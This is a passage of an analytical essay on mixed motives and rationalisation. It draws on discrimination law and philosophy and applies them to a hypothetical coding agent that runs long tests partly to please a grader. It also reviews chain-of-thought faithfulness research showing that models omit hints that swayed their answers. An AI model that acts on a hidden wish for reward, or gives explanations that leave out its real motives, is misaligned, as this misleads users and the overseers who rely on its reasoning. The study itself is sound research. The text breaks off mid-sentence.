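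Verstein argues that "motivating factor" in Title VII means any motive, however small. Suppose a boss has almost decided to dismiss an employee for working unsafely. That reason has a weight of 9.9, and a faint dislike of the employee's national origin adds 0.2, without which the boss would not have acted. If the dislike were too small to be a motivating factor, the employee would fail the motivating-factor test, which Congress meant to be easy, but pass the harder but-for test. Verstein also found no employment case in which a court applied the motivating-factor test, found some forbidden motive and still ruled for the employer. Sullivan agrees that "even a smidgeon of bias" is enough in theory, but says that judges have limited the rule in practice, partly by disregarding prejudiced comments as "stray remarks".

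Katz (2018), in *A Rosetta Stone for Causation*, welcomes this scheme but objects that Verstein doesn't justify giving motives quantities. He argues that the difference between motives that lead to action and those that don't shows only that some are sufficient, and a motive can't be more or less sufficient. His own justification is that the law treats motives as causes, and calling a cause sufficient assumes that it has some amount of force and that the outcome has a threshold. He also finds Verstein's labels confusing, because Case 2 counts as "sole determination" even though the agent isn't liable under the sole-motive standard. Katz would say that approval was both necessary and sufficient in Case 2, and sufficient but not necessary in Case 1.

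Verstein (2018) replies in *Who Cares About the Cult of Ptolemy* that the numbers can simply be coordinates that locate a combination of motives on a graph. He avoids causal terms so that he doesn't have to assume motives are causes. Having three sides, for example, is sufficient for being a triangle but doesn't cause anything to be one. The law might also care about motives because they reveal character, not because of what they caused.

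Katz's terms are clearer for the two cases, but Verstein's last point is important. The but-for test is a natural choice for a court deciding whether an employee lost her job because of prejudice. But a court deciding whether the employer treated her sex as a reason to reject her should reach the same answer whether her manner had a weight of 4 or 11. Verstein's *The Failure of Mixed Motives Jurisprudence* (2018) argues that the but-for standard is intuitive but mistaken, and calls its wide acceptance the most important failure in this area of law. Case 1 shows why someone might agree. The employer escapes liability because it also had a sufficient lawful reason, though its forbidden motive was just as active as in Case 2.

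### When the stated reason is true

Most employees can't prove directly what their employer was thinking. *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973) gave them an indirect way to prove it. The employee first shows facts that suggest discrimination, such as that she was qualified for her job and that her employer treated similar people outside her group better. The employer then offers a lawful reason. Finally, the employee must show that this reason is a pretext, a cover for discrimination. *Stripping Title VII Down to Its Bare Essentials* (2025) calls this framework the most significant and pervasive rule that judges have added to Title VII.

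*Because of Bostock* (Wyman 2021) recounts the case of Jennifer Chavez, a car technician who had a spotless disciplinary record before she came out as transgender. Her supervisor then told her to "tone things down" when she talked about her transition. The owner of the repair shop said her transition made him nervous and might affect his business, and told her not to wear a dress or miniskirt to and from work. On a lawyer's advice, managers began writing her up for problems with her work. One freezing January morning, she sat in a car she was repairing to keep warm while she waited for parts, and fell asleep. The shop dismissed her for sleeping on the job.

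Chavez had plenty of circumstantial evidence of discrimination, but her pretext claim failed because she had been asleep, as the shop said, and so couldn't show that its reason was false. The appeals court let her argue that her gender identity was a motivating factor, but no court ever decided whether it was, because federal regulators had the employer's assets frozen in an unrelated case.

In Wyman's hypothetical, the shop would have kept Chavez if she had either stayed awake or not come out. Both motives are but-for causes of her dismissal, so under *Bostock* she should be able to get full remedies. But courts that require her to disprove the stated reason will rule against her, because the nap really was one of the shop's reasons. Wyman concludes that these courts assume a dismissal has only one but-for cause.

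This criticism seems right, and the difficulty goes beyond but-for causes. An employer's reason can be false because the employee never did what the employer says she did, or because she did it but the employer didn't care, as in Case 4. Some courts want evidence against the "core facts" of the employer's account, but such evidence can't expose an employer in Case 4 whose facts are accurate. A reason can also be true without being enough alone, since Chavez would have been asleep whether the nap had a weight of 6 or 11.

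Wyman reports that some courts have nevertheless treated an employee's failure to prove pretext as if the employer had proved the same-decision defence. This is a mistake because, in Case 2, nobody could show that the stated reason was a pretext, since it is genuine, yet that reason alone would not have led to the same decision.

The honest-belief rule is easier to defend as an account of motives. Under this rule, courts accept a mistaken reason if the employer genuinely believed it. An employer can, after all, act on a false belief that an employee stole something. But that belief shows only that the employer had a reason, not that it acted on that reason or had no other.

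The appeals court that heard Chavez's case has since made it clearer that a true reason does not necessarily end a lawsuit. In *Ismael v. Roundtree*, decided in December 2025, a deputy sheriff of Iraqi descent had complained that a lieutenant called him a terrorist. Eight days later the sheriff's office dismissed him, saying he had used his patrol car to look for another job. A trial judge ruled against him because he had not proved pretext. Seyfarth's *Ismael v. Roundtree*, a law firm's summary of the decision, explains that the appeals court reversed the ruling because the judge should also have asked whether all the evidence together formed a "convincing mosaic" of retaliation. Bloomberg Government's *Two Justices Back Critics of Pretext in Job Discrimination Test* says this evidence can include suspicious timing, shifting justifications and patterns of bias. An employee can offer such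 evidence without denying that the employer's complaint was true.

The Supreme Court has not yet settled the dispute. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), it unanimously rejected a rule that made discrimination harder to prove for members of majority groups. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, added that the *McDonnell Douglas* framework has no basis in the text of Title VII and that lower courts are free not to use it. *Debate Over McDonnell Douglas Burden-Shifting Framework Continues* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that on 5 October 2026 the Court declined to hear two cases about the framework, one of which directly raised the question of whether an employee must disprove the employer's stated reason. *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit* (Elletson, 2026) reports another refusal two weeks later.

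### Burdens of proof and remedies

Much of this law doesn't bear on what explains an action. Suppose the evidence makes it equally likely that a lawful complaint would or would not have been enough for a dismissal. If the employee sues for sex discrimination, the employer loses on that point because it has to prove the same-decision defence, but if she sues for age discrimination, she loses because *Gross* puts the burden on her. The employer's motives might be just as strong in one case as in the other. Similarly, under the *McDonnell Douglas* framework, the employer only has to offer a lawful reason, not prove that it acted on it.

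Remedies are also a poor guide to why someone acted. When Congress made the same-decision defence a way to avoid damages rather than liability, it changed what employers owe without changing why they dismiss people. The Court in *Mt. Healthy* was also concerned with remedies. It didn't want a teacher who would have lost his job anyway to get it back merely because he had also spoken out. That is a good reason not to reinstate him, but it doesn't show that his speech played no part in the board's decision.

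Even a jury's finding that an employer would have made the same decision anyway may be weak evidence of the employer's motives. Wyman cites Judge Tatel's warning that jurors may "split the baby" by finding that discrimination played a part but made no difference. Sullivan notes that this kind of compromise usually leaves the employee with no money, although her lawyer is paid.

The distinction between having a motive and needing it to reach the same decision doesn't depend on these rules. An employer can prove that Hopkins's manner would have been enough to reject her, and therefore owe her no damages under the 1991 Act. But if her sex was also a motivating factor, a truthful answer about the employer's reasons would, by the definition in *Price Waterhouse*, have included that she was a woman.

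## Whether the other motive gave the reason its weight

To apply the same-decision defence, a court removes the forbidden motive but keeps the employer's standards as they were. If the partners at Price Waterhouse cared so much about a pleasant manner only because Hopkins was a woman, her manner might have been enough on its own to reject her, and the firm could have won on that point, even though most of the weight the partners gave it came from prejudice. Similarly, the coding agent in Case 3 gave the user's benefit a weight of 11, which was enough alone, but 8 of the 11 came from its wish for approval.

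The user's benefit did move this agent, but some philosophers think people can rationalise even with reasons that move them. In their view, the fault lies in how the reason came to seem good enough.

### Grounds that become causes

Schwitzgebel's blog post of 2015, where the phrase "very different" comes from, offers a definition in four clauses. A person rationalises a claim if:

1. they believe it;
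2. they try to justify the belief explicitly, so that it will look rational to themselves or to others;
3. in doing so, they come to accept one or more justifications as the rational grounds of their belief; and
4. the causes of the belief are very different from those grounds.

The fourth clause allows the grounds to play some part in causing the belief. Ruling this out would be simpler, but Schwitzgebel avoids doing so for three reasons. People who find grounds for a belief afterwards usually start to rely on them, so the grounds help sustain the belief. If they had found nothing remotely plausible, they might have given the belief up, so even a poor justification can be a minor cause. People can also get their grounds slightly wrong without rationalising. You might think you believe some piece of news because Isaura told you, when it was her husband Jeffrey who did. Your belief is sustained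 by the memory that someone trustworthy told you, which is close enough to the reason you would give that you aren't rationalising.

So a rationaliser's stated grounds may be causes, as long as neither they nor anything close to them plays a major role, or the role one would hope for. This leaves Cases 2 and 3 unclear. In Case 2, the user's benefit supplies 4 of the 16 units of support, and it is hard to say whether that is a major role. In Case 3, it supplies 11 of 23. That seems major, but it isn't the role one would hope for, because most of the 11 comes from the wish for approval.

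Some readers of the post worried that the definition would count respectable thinkers as rationalising. A scientist may accept a theory on a hunch and only later find good evidence for it, so the evidence is very different from what first caused the belief. Schwitzgebel replied that once someone properly accepts a good justification, it becomes an important new cause of the belief, perhaps alongside the old one. The belief may then be overdetermined, but he would rather not call it a rationalisation. Schwitzgebel and Ellis later called this "basis shifting", where someone starts out biased, happens to find fully satisfactory grounds, and from then on holds the belief on those grounds.

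An agent can't change why it did something after it has finished. After the run in Case 4, the agent may come to believe, with good reason, that the payment code needed an hour of testing. It can then honestly justify the run by saying "The full run was worth it, because a bug would have harmed you", but it would still be false to say "I ran it because a bug would have harmed you". An agent can, however, gain a second motive during an hour-long run. If it thinks of the user after twenty minutes, and from then on the user's benefit helps to keep it going, that benefit is part of why it finished the run, though not of why it started.

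### Reasoning towards a favoured conclusion

In their later account of rationalisation, Schwitzgebel and Ellis put more emphasis on how people reason. A person favours a conclusion because of a distorting factor, such as self-interest, that is not good evidence for it. The same factor biases both their search for a justification and their judgement of what they find. They end up endorsing a justification that doesn't mention the factor. They must accept that justification, at least weakly and for a time, so a deliberate lie doesn't count as rationalisation.

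Their main example is Dana, who buys a newspaper and notices at once that she has been given a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She tells herself that a man who can't give correct change shouldn't be selling newspapers, that he sold her wet papers a couple of times last week, and that almost everyone keeps extra change. If she had seen someone else receive the money, she would have thought it plainly wrong for them to keep it.

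The wet papers give Dana a real complaint, and she might reasonably have asked for a refund. But because she wants the money, she treats a few damp pages as grounds for keeping nineteen dollars that aren't hers. The agent in Case 3 does something similar with the risk of a bug.

For Schwitzgebel and Ellis, to rationalise an action is to rationalise a belief about it, for instance that it was permissible or not foolish. The relevant belief for the coding agent is that the full suite is worth an hour. Their but-for test for beliefs, Test A below, is one of a pair:

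- **Test A:** Without the justifications you gave, you would have stayed about as confident, either by finding another justification or by giving up on justifying the belief.
- **Test B:** Without your preference, you would not have thought those justifications good enough to support that much confidence.

To apply these to the four cases, we can replace "about as confident" with "still runs the full suite" and "good enough" with a weight of at least 10. All four agents then meet Test A because approval alone was enough in every case, so the test doesn't distinguish between them.

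Test B separates Case 3 from Case 1. Without the wish for approval, the user's benefit would keep its weight of 11 in Case 1 but fall to 3 in Case 3, which is not enough.

The other two cases are harder for Test B. The agent in Case 2 also meets the test, since it would not think a weight of 4 good enough without the approval. But it doesn't think so with the approval either, and it appraises the user's benefit fairly. Test B detects bias only when the preference changes the agent's verdict on the reason, so we need to know the verdict both with and without the preference. In Case 4, the harm to the user would justify the run on a fair appraisal, so the agent doesn't meet Test B, even though its stated reason played no part in causing the run.

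Schwitzgebel and Ellis expect exceptions like this, so they call both tests diagnostic rather than necessary or sufficient for rationalising. Even a habitual rationaliser sometimes finds a reason that would convince a careful person. Test A can fail too, because strongly motivated people may have to abandon a conclusion if they can't find a minimally plausible case for it. Dana might have returned the money if she could think of nothing to say against the newspaper seller. Her excuses would then be but-for causes of her keeping it, and she would still be rationalising.

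### Preferences that do not distort

A preference can change the weight an agent gives a reason without distorting that weight. Suppose that without a grader, the agent would have skimmed the payment code and given the user's benefit a weight of 3. Because it wants approval, it reads the code carefully and discovers that the program can charge a customer twice. It then correctly gives the user's benefit a weight of 11. The agent meets Test B, because without its preference it would not have thought the reason good enough. But the preference made its appraisal more accurate, so the agent is not rationalising. In Case 3, by contrast, a fair appraisal would give the user's benefit a weight of 3.

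Favouring a conclusion in advance is also sometimes reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine reading that a lobby group for ice-cream makers has found that eating large amounts of ice cream adds three years to your life. You would be right to assume that the study is flawed and to look hard for the flaw. Your bias against the study is well grounded, so it is not a distorting factor.

The grader's approval might give the agent good grounds of this kind. If developers reward full runs mainly on code where bugs have done damage, an agent that expects a reward has some evidence that bugs are dangerous here. It might be justified in raising the weight of the user's benefit from 3 to 5 when it learns what the grader rewards. But wanting the reward is not evidence about the code, so any part of the increase that comes from wanting it is still bias.

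Bias is harder to detect when it comes from an earlier decision. In another of Schwitzgebel and Ellis's examples, Dana later sees Julio keep extra change from a café. She remembers deciding that it was fine to keep hers, sees no relevant difference, and concludes that it is fine for him too. She wants nothing from this conclusion, so Schwitzgebel and Ellis don't count her inference about Julio as a rationalisation, though it depends on one. The coding agent might likewise save a note that bugs in payment code are very likely, and consult it next month when no grader is involved. It would then have no wish for approval to remove, so we could find the fault only by tracing the note back to the earlier run.

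### Qualifications that change in importance

Employers and admissions officers often choose between people with different strengths, and people can honestly disagree about which strengths matter more. Psychologists have studied whether people take advantage of this to justify choices they favour for other reasons.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe one such experiment, published by Gordon Hodson, John Dovidio and Samuel Gaertner in 2002. Participants assessed college applicants, some with high college board scores but mediocre high school achievement, and others with the reverse. Photographs showed whether each applicant was Black or white. Participants who had earlier scored high on a measure of aversive racism, a prejudice most of them would presumably disavow, tended to give Black applicants worse assessments. When the researchers then asked how important each qualification was, these participants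 tended to say that whichever one was weaker for the Black applicant mattered more. Low-prejudice participants did not show this pattern.

Both qualifications are relevant to college admission, so someone who cites an applicant's low board scores is giving a real reason. But the weight participants gave that reason depended on the applicant's race. The experiment is similar to applying Test B to groups of people, changing the applicant's race and holding the qualifications fixed. It doesn't show which individuals were biased, because any one participant might have valued board scores all along.

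Participants said how important the qualifications were after they had assessed the applicants, so they might have given the missing qualification extra weight while they were deciding, as in Case 3. Or they might have disliked the applicant first and adjusted their criteria only when asked about them, which is closer to Case 4.

Other experiments suggest that it is not only prejudiced people who shift their criteria. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of hiring and college admissions, covering both gender and race. Some participants had a motive to favour their own group, and others a different one. They justified their choices by inflating the value of whatever qualifications gave their preferred candidate an advantage. According to the paper, this lets people judge by race or gender and still appear unbiased, even to themselves.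 That fits the requirement that a rationaliser accept the justification, at least to some extent.

Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen's *Constructed Criteria* (2005) goes further towards showing that the shifting weights affect the decision. In one of their studies, participants considered a man or a woman for the job of police chief. Some candidates were streetwise and others were well educated. Participants tended to treat whichever strengths the man had as essential. But when they committed to hiring criteria before learning the candidate's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

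If participants had chosen the man for his gender alone and thought of the criteria afterwards, fixing the criteria first would probably not have changed their choice. It did, so the criteria seem to have had some influence, as in Case 3. Perhaps participants sincerely came to think that the man's strengths mattered more. Or perhaps, like Dana, they would only do what they wanted if they could find a respectable reason for it. In either case, the qualification they cited helped cause the decision, and it did so partly because a man had it.

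Later evidence on rationalisation in general is mixed. Schwitzgebel and Ellis report experiments in which Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and to two groups of non-philosophers. The order in which people read the dilemmas influenced their judgements, though the order is no evidence of what is right. When asked afterwards about general moral principles, the philosophers, despite their expertise, were at least as likely as the others to endorse principles that fitted the judgements the order had produced. This resembles the hiring results, with principles in place of qualifications.

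But Uhlmann himself is one of several psychologists who have since argued that rationalisation is a rare and weak influence on people. They were responding to *Rationalization is rational* (2020), in which Cushman concedes that the effects in standard laboratory experiments are usually small. In one experiment, researchers tricked people into thinking they had unconsciously chosen one holiday destination over another. This shifted their later preference by only 0.06 of a point on a six-point scale.

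That figure shouldn't count for much against the hiring studies. The holiday researchers assigned the "choice" at random, so participants had no prior favourite to defend, whereas those who preferred a male police chief had one. But the figure is still a reason not to assume that strong biases like the one in Case 3 are common. Schwitzgebel and Ellis accept that there is no straightforward way to measure how often people rationalise in everyday life, and that scholars can reasonably disagree about how far laboratory results apply there.

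### Cushman's defence of rationalisation

Cushman thinks psychologists have overlooked what rationalisation is for. He defines it as making up, after an action, the beliefs and desires that would have made it rational. People often go on to adopt these beliefs and desires. This can make sense because people act on instincts, habits and social norms, as well as from good reasoning or by mistake. Natural selection, experience and culture have shaped these instincts, habits and norms, which can contain useful information that the person has never put into words.

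In Fiji, it is taboo for pregnant and nursing women to eat certain kinds of seafood. Most of these foods contain toxins that are especially dangerous to fetuses and infants, but most mothers avoid them because of the taboo. A mother trying to explain her own behaviour might conclude that she avoids the fish because they are dangerous. That isn't why she has been avoiding them, but the fish are dangerous, and her new belief that they are may lead her to keep them away from her baby and from anyone who is ill.

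Cushman has an answer to the worry that people could invent any belief at all to fit what they did. Ideally, they would choose among possible beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule recommends:

P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief).

Someone who instinctively recoils from a snake might explain this by supposing that snakes bite, or that they shoot crossbows. Either belief would make it sensible to recoil, so the recoil itself doesn't favour one explanation over the other. But the prior probability of the crossbow belief is tiny, given what the person already knows about animals. Cushman claims only that people approximate this kind of inference, not that they calculate the probabilities.

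In a commentary on the article, Ellis and Schwitzgebel reply that he has described an atypical form of rationalisation. Dana rationalises before she keeps the money, and her reasoning makes it easier for her to keep it. She is defending a judgement as well as an action, and her interest in the money distorts her reasoning. It is not obvious that any useful information passes from one part of her mind to another.

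They also think that Cushman's emphasis on the usefulness of rationalisation obscures the harm it does to discussion. If someone holds a view for the reason they give, you can change their mind by showing that the view is wrong, that the reason is false, or that the reason doesn't support the view. The last two usually fail with a rationaliser. If you persuade Dana that the newspapers weren't wet, she will look for another excuse, because their being wet was never the main reason for her view.

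Cushman accepts much of this. He now distinguishes self-serving rationalisation, which presents one's behaviour in a favourable light, from self-benefitting rationalisation, which improves later reasoning. He leaves open whether they share a mechanism. He also argues that experiments may underestimate the self-benefitting kind, because psychologists usually arrange for people to act randomly or badly, so their actions offer nothing worth learning.

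The distinction is helpful, but it doesn't vindicate the agent in Case 3. At best, Cushman shows that a false story about one's motives can lead to true beliefs about the world. Whether the agent gains true beliefs this way depends on its grader. If the grader rewards full runs where bugs are dangerous, the agent may learn something true by treating its own inclination as a sign of danger. If the grader rewards long runs regardless of the danger, the agent will learn to overestimate the risk. Even in the first case, the new belief is more useful for deciding about the next run than for explaining the last one.

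### How much bias is too much?

Few people appraise their reasons without bias, so a definition that counted any bias as rationalisation would include almost everyone. Test B is narrower because it counts a preference only if it changes whether the reason looks good enough, but this limit doesn't track how biased the appraisal is.

| Agent | Fair weight of the user's benefit | Added by bias | Total | Meets Test B? |
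|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight bias | 9.8 | 0.4 | 10.2 | Yes |
| Case 3 | 3 | 8 | 11 | Yes |
| Strong bias, serious danger | 15 | 12 | 27 | No |

The first agent judges risk almost fairly, but its case was so close to the threshold that a slight bias changed the decision. The last agent judges risk very poorly, but this time the danger was serious enough that concern for the user, fairly judged, would have justified the run anyway. We should still trust the last agent's next appraisal much less than the first's.

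An explanation of a particular run is mainly about the second question, so Test B checks the right thing, but it is too strict near the threshold. A shortfall of 0.2 is smaller than the mistakes a careful agent might make with no preference, and it would be odd to call the first agent a rationaliser for it. One could instead count an agent as a rationaliser only if the fair weight falls short by more than an ordinary margin of error. With a margin of 1, say, the first agent would not count as one, but the agent in Case 3, where the shortfall is 7, would. The exact margin would be arbitrary, which fits Schwitzgebel and Ellis's view that there is no sharp line.

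A small bias can still matter a great deal to the outcome. Schwitzgebel and Ellis point out that even slight overconfidence is dangerous in someone deciding whether to convict a defendant. Small biases can also add up, because a preference tends to push every estimate in the same direction. Suppose the agent estimates the harm to the user by multiplying five figures: the chance of a bug, the chance that the short tests miss it, the number of payments affected each day, the average loss on each, and the number of days before anyone notices. If it overestimates each by 30%, its answer is too high by a factor of

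1.3⁵ ≈ 3.7.

If the weight of the user's benefit rises in proportion to the expected harm, a fair weight of 3 becomes about 11, as in Case 3. None of the five estimates would look outrageous by itself. Ordinary mistakes would partly cancel out, since some would be too high and others too low. So any allowance for error has to apply to the final weight, not to each step.

The agent in Case 3 would have trouble noticing any of this. Schwitzgebel and Ellis cite research finding that people tend to see themselves as less biased than others, and warn that looking for bias in one's own reasoning can make matters worse, because someone who finds none may become even more confident. The agent could check its five estimates, find each reasonable, and sincerely tell the user that the risk justified an hour of testing. It would do better to decide how much risk justifies the full suite, and how to estimate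 that risk, before it learns what the grader rewards.

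## Whether leaving out a sufficient motive makes an explanation misleading

An agent can assess its reasons fairly, name one of them truthfully, and still mislead the person who asked. In Case 1, the user's benefit had an unbiased weight of 11 and helped cause the run. But when the agent says "I ran the full suite because a bug would harm you", the user will probably conclude that the grader didn't influence the decision. Perhaps the agent's fault is that it didn't mention the grader.

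### What a single reason suggests

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate, and so convey more than their words literally mean. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the conversation requires. If someone acted for two reasons and mentions only one, a listener who trusts them to follow the maxim will infer that it was their only reason, or at least their main one. Grice called what a speaker implies in this way an implicature.

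A speaker can mislead by implicature without lying. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers that she has to work. If she knows she doesn't have to work, she is lying. If she does have to work but is going to the party anyway, her answer is true, though she may be misleading Alan. The agent in Case 1 resembles a Barb who does have to work. It could easily prevent the misunderstanding by saying the user's benefit was one of its reasons.

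Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, apply Grice's idea to causal explanations. In one of their examples, Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross with him. Bob knows his lateness is part of the reason, but he also forgot Charlie's birthday last week and wonders whether that matters too. He asks Alice why Charlie is cross, and she says it is because Bob was late. Bob already knew that, so he learns something only from Alice not mentioning the birthday.

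They model this kind of inference with probabilities. Suppose the user thinks it equally likely that the agent ran the suite for the user's benefit alone, for approval alone, or for both. Harding and colleagues count "because" as literally true if it introduces a real cause, and they treat both factors as causes when an event is overdetermined. So if the user takes the agent literally, its answer rules out only approval alone, and the other two possibilities each have a probability of one half. But the user may also think about what the agent would have said in each case. Suppose an agent with both motives would mention only the user's benefit a quarter of the time. The probability that it had both is then

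0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.2.

The agent has said nothing false, but the user has become much more confident that approval played no part.

Experimental evidence suggests that people draw conclusions from which cause a speaker cites. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022), in *Inference from explanation*, found that people who knew how the causes of an event combined could infer from an explanation whether the cited cause was normal, and that people who knew whether it was normal could infer how the causes combined. These experiments concerned the causes of events, so they are only indirect evidence about what people infer when someone explains their own motives.

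### Every explanation selects

If giving one reason always misled people about the others, hardly any explanation would be acceptable. Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, describes a car crash whose causes include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these has its own causes, which eventually include the birth of the driver's grandmother. Lewis holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. Nobody could give all of it, so people who name different causes of a crash need not disagree. They may be interested in different parts of its history, such as the most blameworthy or the easiest to remedy. Under Grice's maxim of quantity, speakers also should not give more information than the conversation requires.

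This is a good defence of leaving out some causes, but it doesn't justify every omission. If the drunk driver tells the police that he crashed because the road was icy, he names a real cause and omits the one they most need to know about. Lewis himself allows that an explanation can be unsatisfactory because it contains too little information. We still have to decide whether omitting the grader's approval is more like omitting the grandmother's birth or the driver's drinking.

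Whether leaving out a motive misleads people depends partly on what they already know. A nurse who says that she took her job to help patients doesn't mislead anyone about her salary, because everyone knows that hospitals pay nurses and that few nurses could afford to work for nothing. In terms of the calculation above, a nurse with both motives would almost always mention only the patients, so we can infer very little from her not mentioning the money. Similarly, if users came to know that agents almost never mention their graders, an agent that didn't mention approval would no longer mislead them, though they would also learn less from its explanations.

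Some philosophers think a complete explanation of an action should include even the reasons against it. In *Con-Reasons and the Causal Theory of Action*, Payton (2014) considers his decision to keep working on a paper instead of taking a nap. If he explained it without mentioning any reason for the nap, he would seem to have considered only one side, which would have been irrational. One might object that his reasons for napping explain nothing, because he would have kept working without them. Payton replies that the strength of the reasons also matters, since he would have taken the nap if his reasons for working had been somewhat weaker and his reasons for napping somewhat stronger.

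A similar reply applies to approval in Case 1. The agent would have run the suite without approval, but if the user's benefit had weighed 9 instead of 11, the run would have depended on it. Payton's argument is therefore a reason to include approval in a complete explanation. By the same argument, a complete explanation would also have to mention the lost hour, the agent's main reason against the run.

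But the user knows that the full suite takes an hour, so an agent that doesn't mention this hasn't misled anyone. An explanation can therefore be incomplete in Payton's sense without being misleading. It would be different if the user didn't know how close the decision was. If the agent had nearly settled for the short tests, the user might want to know, because the agent might choose them next time.

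### What the listener will expect next

This suggests that leaving out a motive misleads the listener if knowing about it would change what they expect the agent to do next. Another example from Harding and colleagues supports this. Bob comes home to find that someone has been drinking his milk. Charlie and Dana both drank some, and either of them alone would have emptied the carton. Bob asks Alice what happened because he wants to stop the thefts. If she names only Charlie, she gives a true cause, but Bob will talk only to Charlie, and Dana will go on taking his milk. Alice should name them both, even though either was enough alone.

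To apply the criterion to the coding agent, suppose the user believes that concern for them was the agent's only motive for running the full suite, and that it was strong enough to make the agent do so. The table compares what the user would expect the agent to do if one thing changed with what it would actually do. The numbers in brackets show the net support for running the full suite, which must reach 10 for the agent to run it.

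| Next time ... | User expects | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| there is no grader | Full suite | Full suite (11) | Short tests (4) | Short tests (3) | Full suite (11) |
| the grader penalises long runs, with a weight of 2 | Full suite | Short tests (9) | Short tests (2) | Short tests (at most 1) | Short tests (9) |
| a bug could not harm the user | Short tests | Full suite (12) | Full suite (12) | Full suite (at least 12) | Full suite (12) |

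In Case 1, the user is right about what the agent will do without a grader, but wrong about the other two situations. Because approval is sufficient alone, the agent will act even when its stated reason is absent, and someone who knows only the stated reason will expect it not to. So if a sufficient motive is still active, a listener who doesn't know about it will be wrong in at least one situation. Whether that matters depends on how likely the situation is. A user who often makes trivial changes to the program will lose an hour each time without understanding why.

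The criterion should apply only to motives the agent acted on. In the swapped version of Case 4, the agent could have run the suite for approval but ran it only for the user's sake. Knowing about the approval motive might change what the user expects, since the agent might act on it when no bug could harm them. The agent still told the whole truth about why it ran the suite. It may have good reason to warn the user about its other dispositions, but they don't belong in an explanation of this run.

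Mentioning a motive isn't always enough either. If the agent in Case 2 said that it ran the suite for the user's sake and "also, a little, because graders like it", the user would still wrongly expect it to run the full suite when there was no grader. The agent also has to give a rough idea of how much each motive mattered.

The criterion also misses some misleading omissions. Suppose a colleague covers your shift both because you are ill and because he wants the overtime pay, but mentions only your illness. He then moves abroad, so you will never have to predict what he does again, but you may buy him a more generous present than if you had known about the pay. Similarly, when Ann Hopkins asked why Price Waterhouse had rejected her, she wasn't trying to predict its next decision. People also use explanations to decide whom to thank, blame or sue. So a change in what the listener expects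 is enough to make an omission misleading, but it isn't necessary, because an omission can also mislead by changing how the listener responds to what has already happened.

Whether an explanation misleads by leaving out a sufficient motive is a separate question from whether the stated reason is a pretext, since everything the agent said may be true. It is also separate from whether the agent meant to deceive, because an agent that doesn't know how much approval influenced it can sincerely mislead the user.

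### The hint test

Grice's argument applies most naturally to the agent's message, which answers a question. A chain of thought usually doesn't answer anyone's question, and it comes with no promise to list the model's motives. But people read chains of thought to find out why a model acted and what it might do next, so an omission can mislead them in the same way. Researchers have studied such omissions mainly with the hint test, which checks whether a model that changes its answer to follow a hint or other cue in the prompt mentions that cue.

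The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). Barez and colleagues report that one of the cues was the order of the options, which Turpin and colleagues rearranged so that the correct choice was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models argued in detail for their wrong answers and never mentioned the order.

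In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They added six types of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA, two collections of exam-style questions, according to *Lie to Me* (2026), which builds on their work. Barez and colleagues report that Claude acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

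These models are from early 2025, and the rates depend heavily on the model and the hint. Barez and colleagues also cite a study by James Chua and Owain Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no comparable training in reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 still left out an influence on its answer in about two-fifths of cases.

### The case for completeness

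Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to be complete so that people can rely on it to understand or predict what the model will do. This is close to the criterion above. They imagine a medical model whose convincing explanation for a recommendation omits the spurious correlation it relied on. A doctor who reads the explanation will expect the model to do equally well with the next patient, for whom the correlation may not hold.

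They consider the objection that this standard is too strict, since people often rationalise too. They reply that in critical fields we can check what people say against documents and other evidence, whereas we often rely on a model's chain of thought without that check. Training can also teach a model to hide its objectives, deliberately or not. And we may inspect a model's internals in ways that would be wrong with a person.

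The worry about training seems the strongest of these. Readers could learn to allow for random omissions, but if training rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the motives it leaves out will tend to be the ones its overseers most want to know about. The fact that we may inspect a model shows that a stricter standard might be practical, but not that an explanation is misleading if it fails to meet that standard.

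Models may have several routes to the same answer. To find the square root of 144, a model might at the same time recall that 12 × 12 is 144, carry out a calculation and match the question to similar ones. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought and the model still answered 12. They conclude that the step had little causal effect. But the experiment shows only that the model didn't need the written step, just as the agent in Case 1 didn't need the user's benefit as a reason to act.

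Redundant routes also make it harder to give a complete explanation. If the model used three routes and any one would have been enough, a complete explanation has to mention all three. Barez and colleagues think that a chain of thought, being a single sequence of steps, can describe at most one of the many simultaneous routes. This seems too pessimistic about language, since "I remembered it, and I also checked by multiplying" describes two routes in one sentence. The claim is more plausible as a description of what models usually write.

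### When a chain is merely incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava call such reasoning incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a model's computation is spread over many components at once and any written account of it has to leave some out. They think the hint test is a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence, but not of whether its written reasoning matches its real reasoning.

The main experiments used three fairly small models and three kinds of hint. The professor hint was the Stanford professor's recommendation. The metadata hint gave an answer in XML, a format for labelling data. The black-squares hint used black squares to mark the correct answers to some worked examples and the suggested answer to the new question.

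They reasoned that if a model leaves out a hint only because it is compressing its reasoning, it should sometimes mention the hint when it answers the question again. So they generated 128 chains of thought for each question. Let *n* be the number that end with the hinted answer, and *c* the number of those that mention the hint. Their measure, faithful@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* chains drawn from the *n* mentions it:

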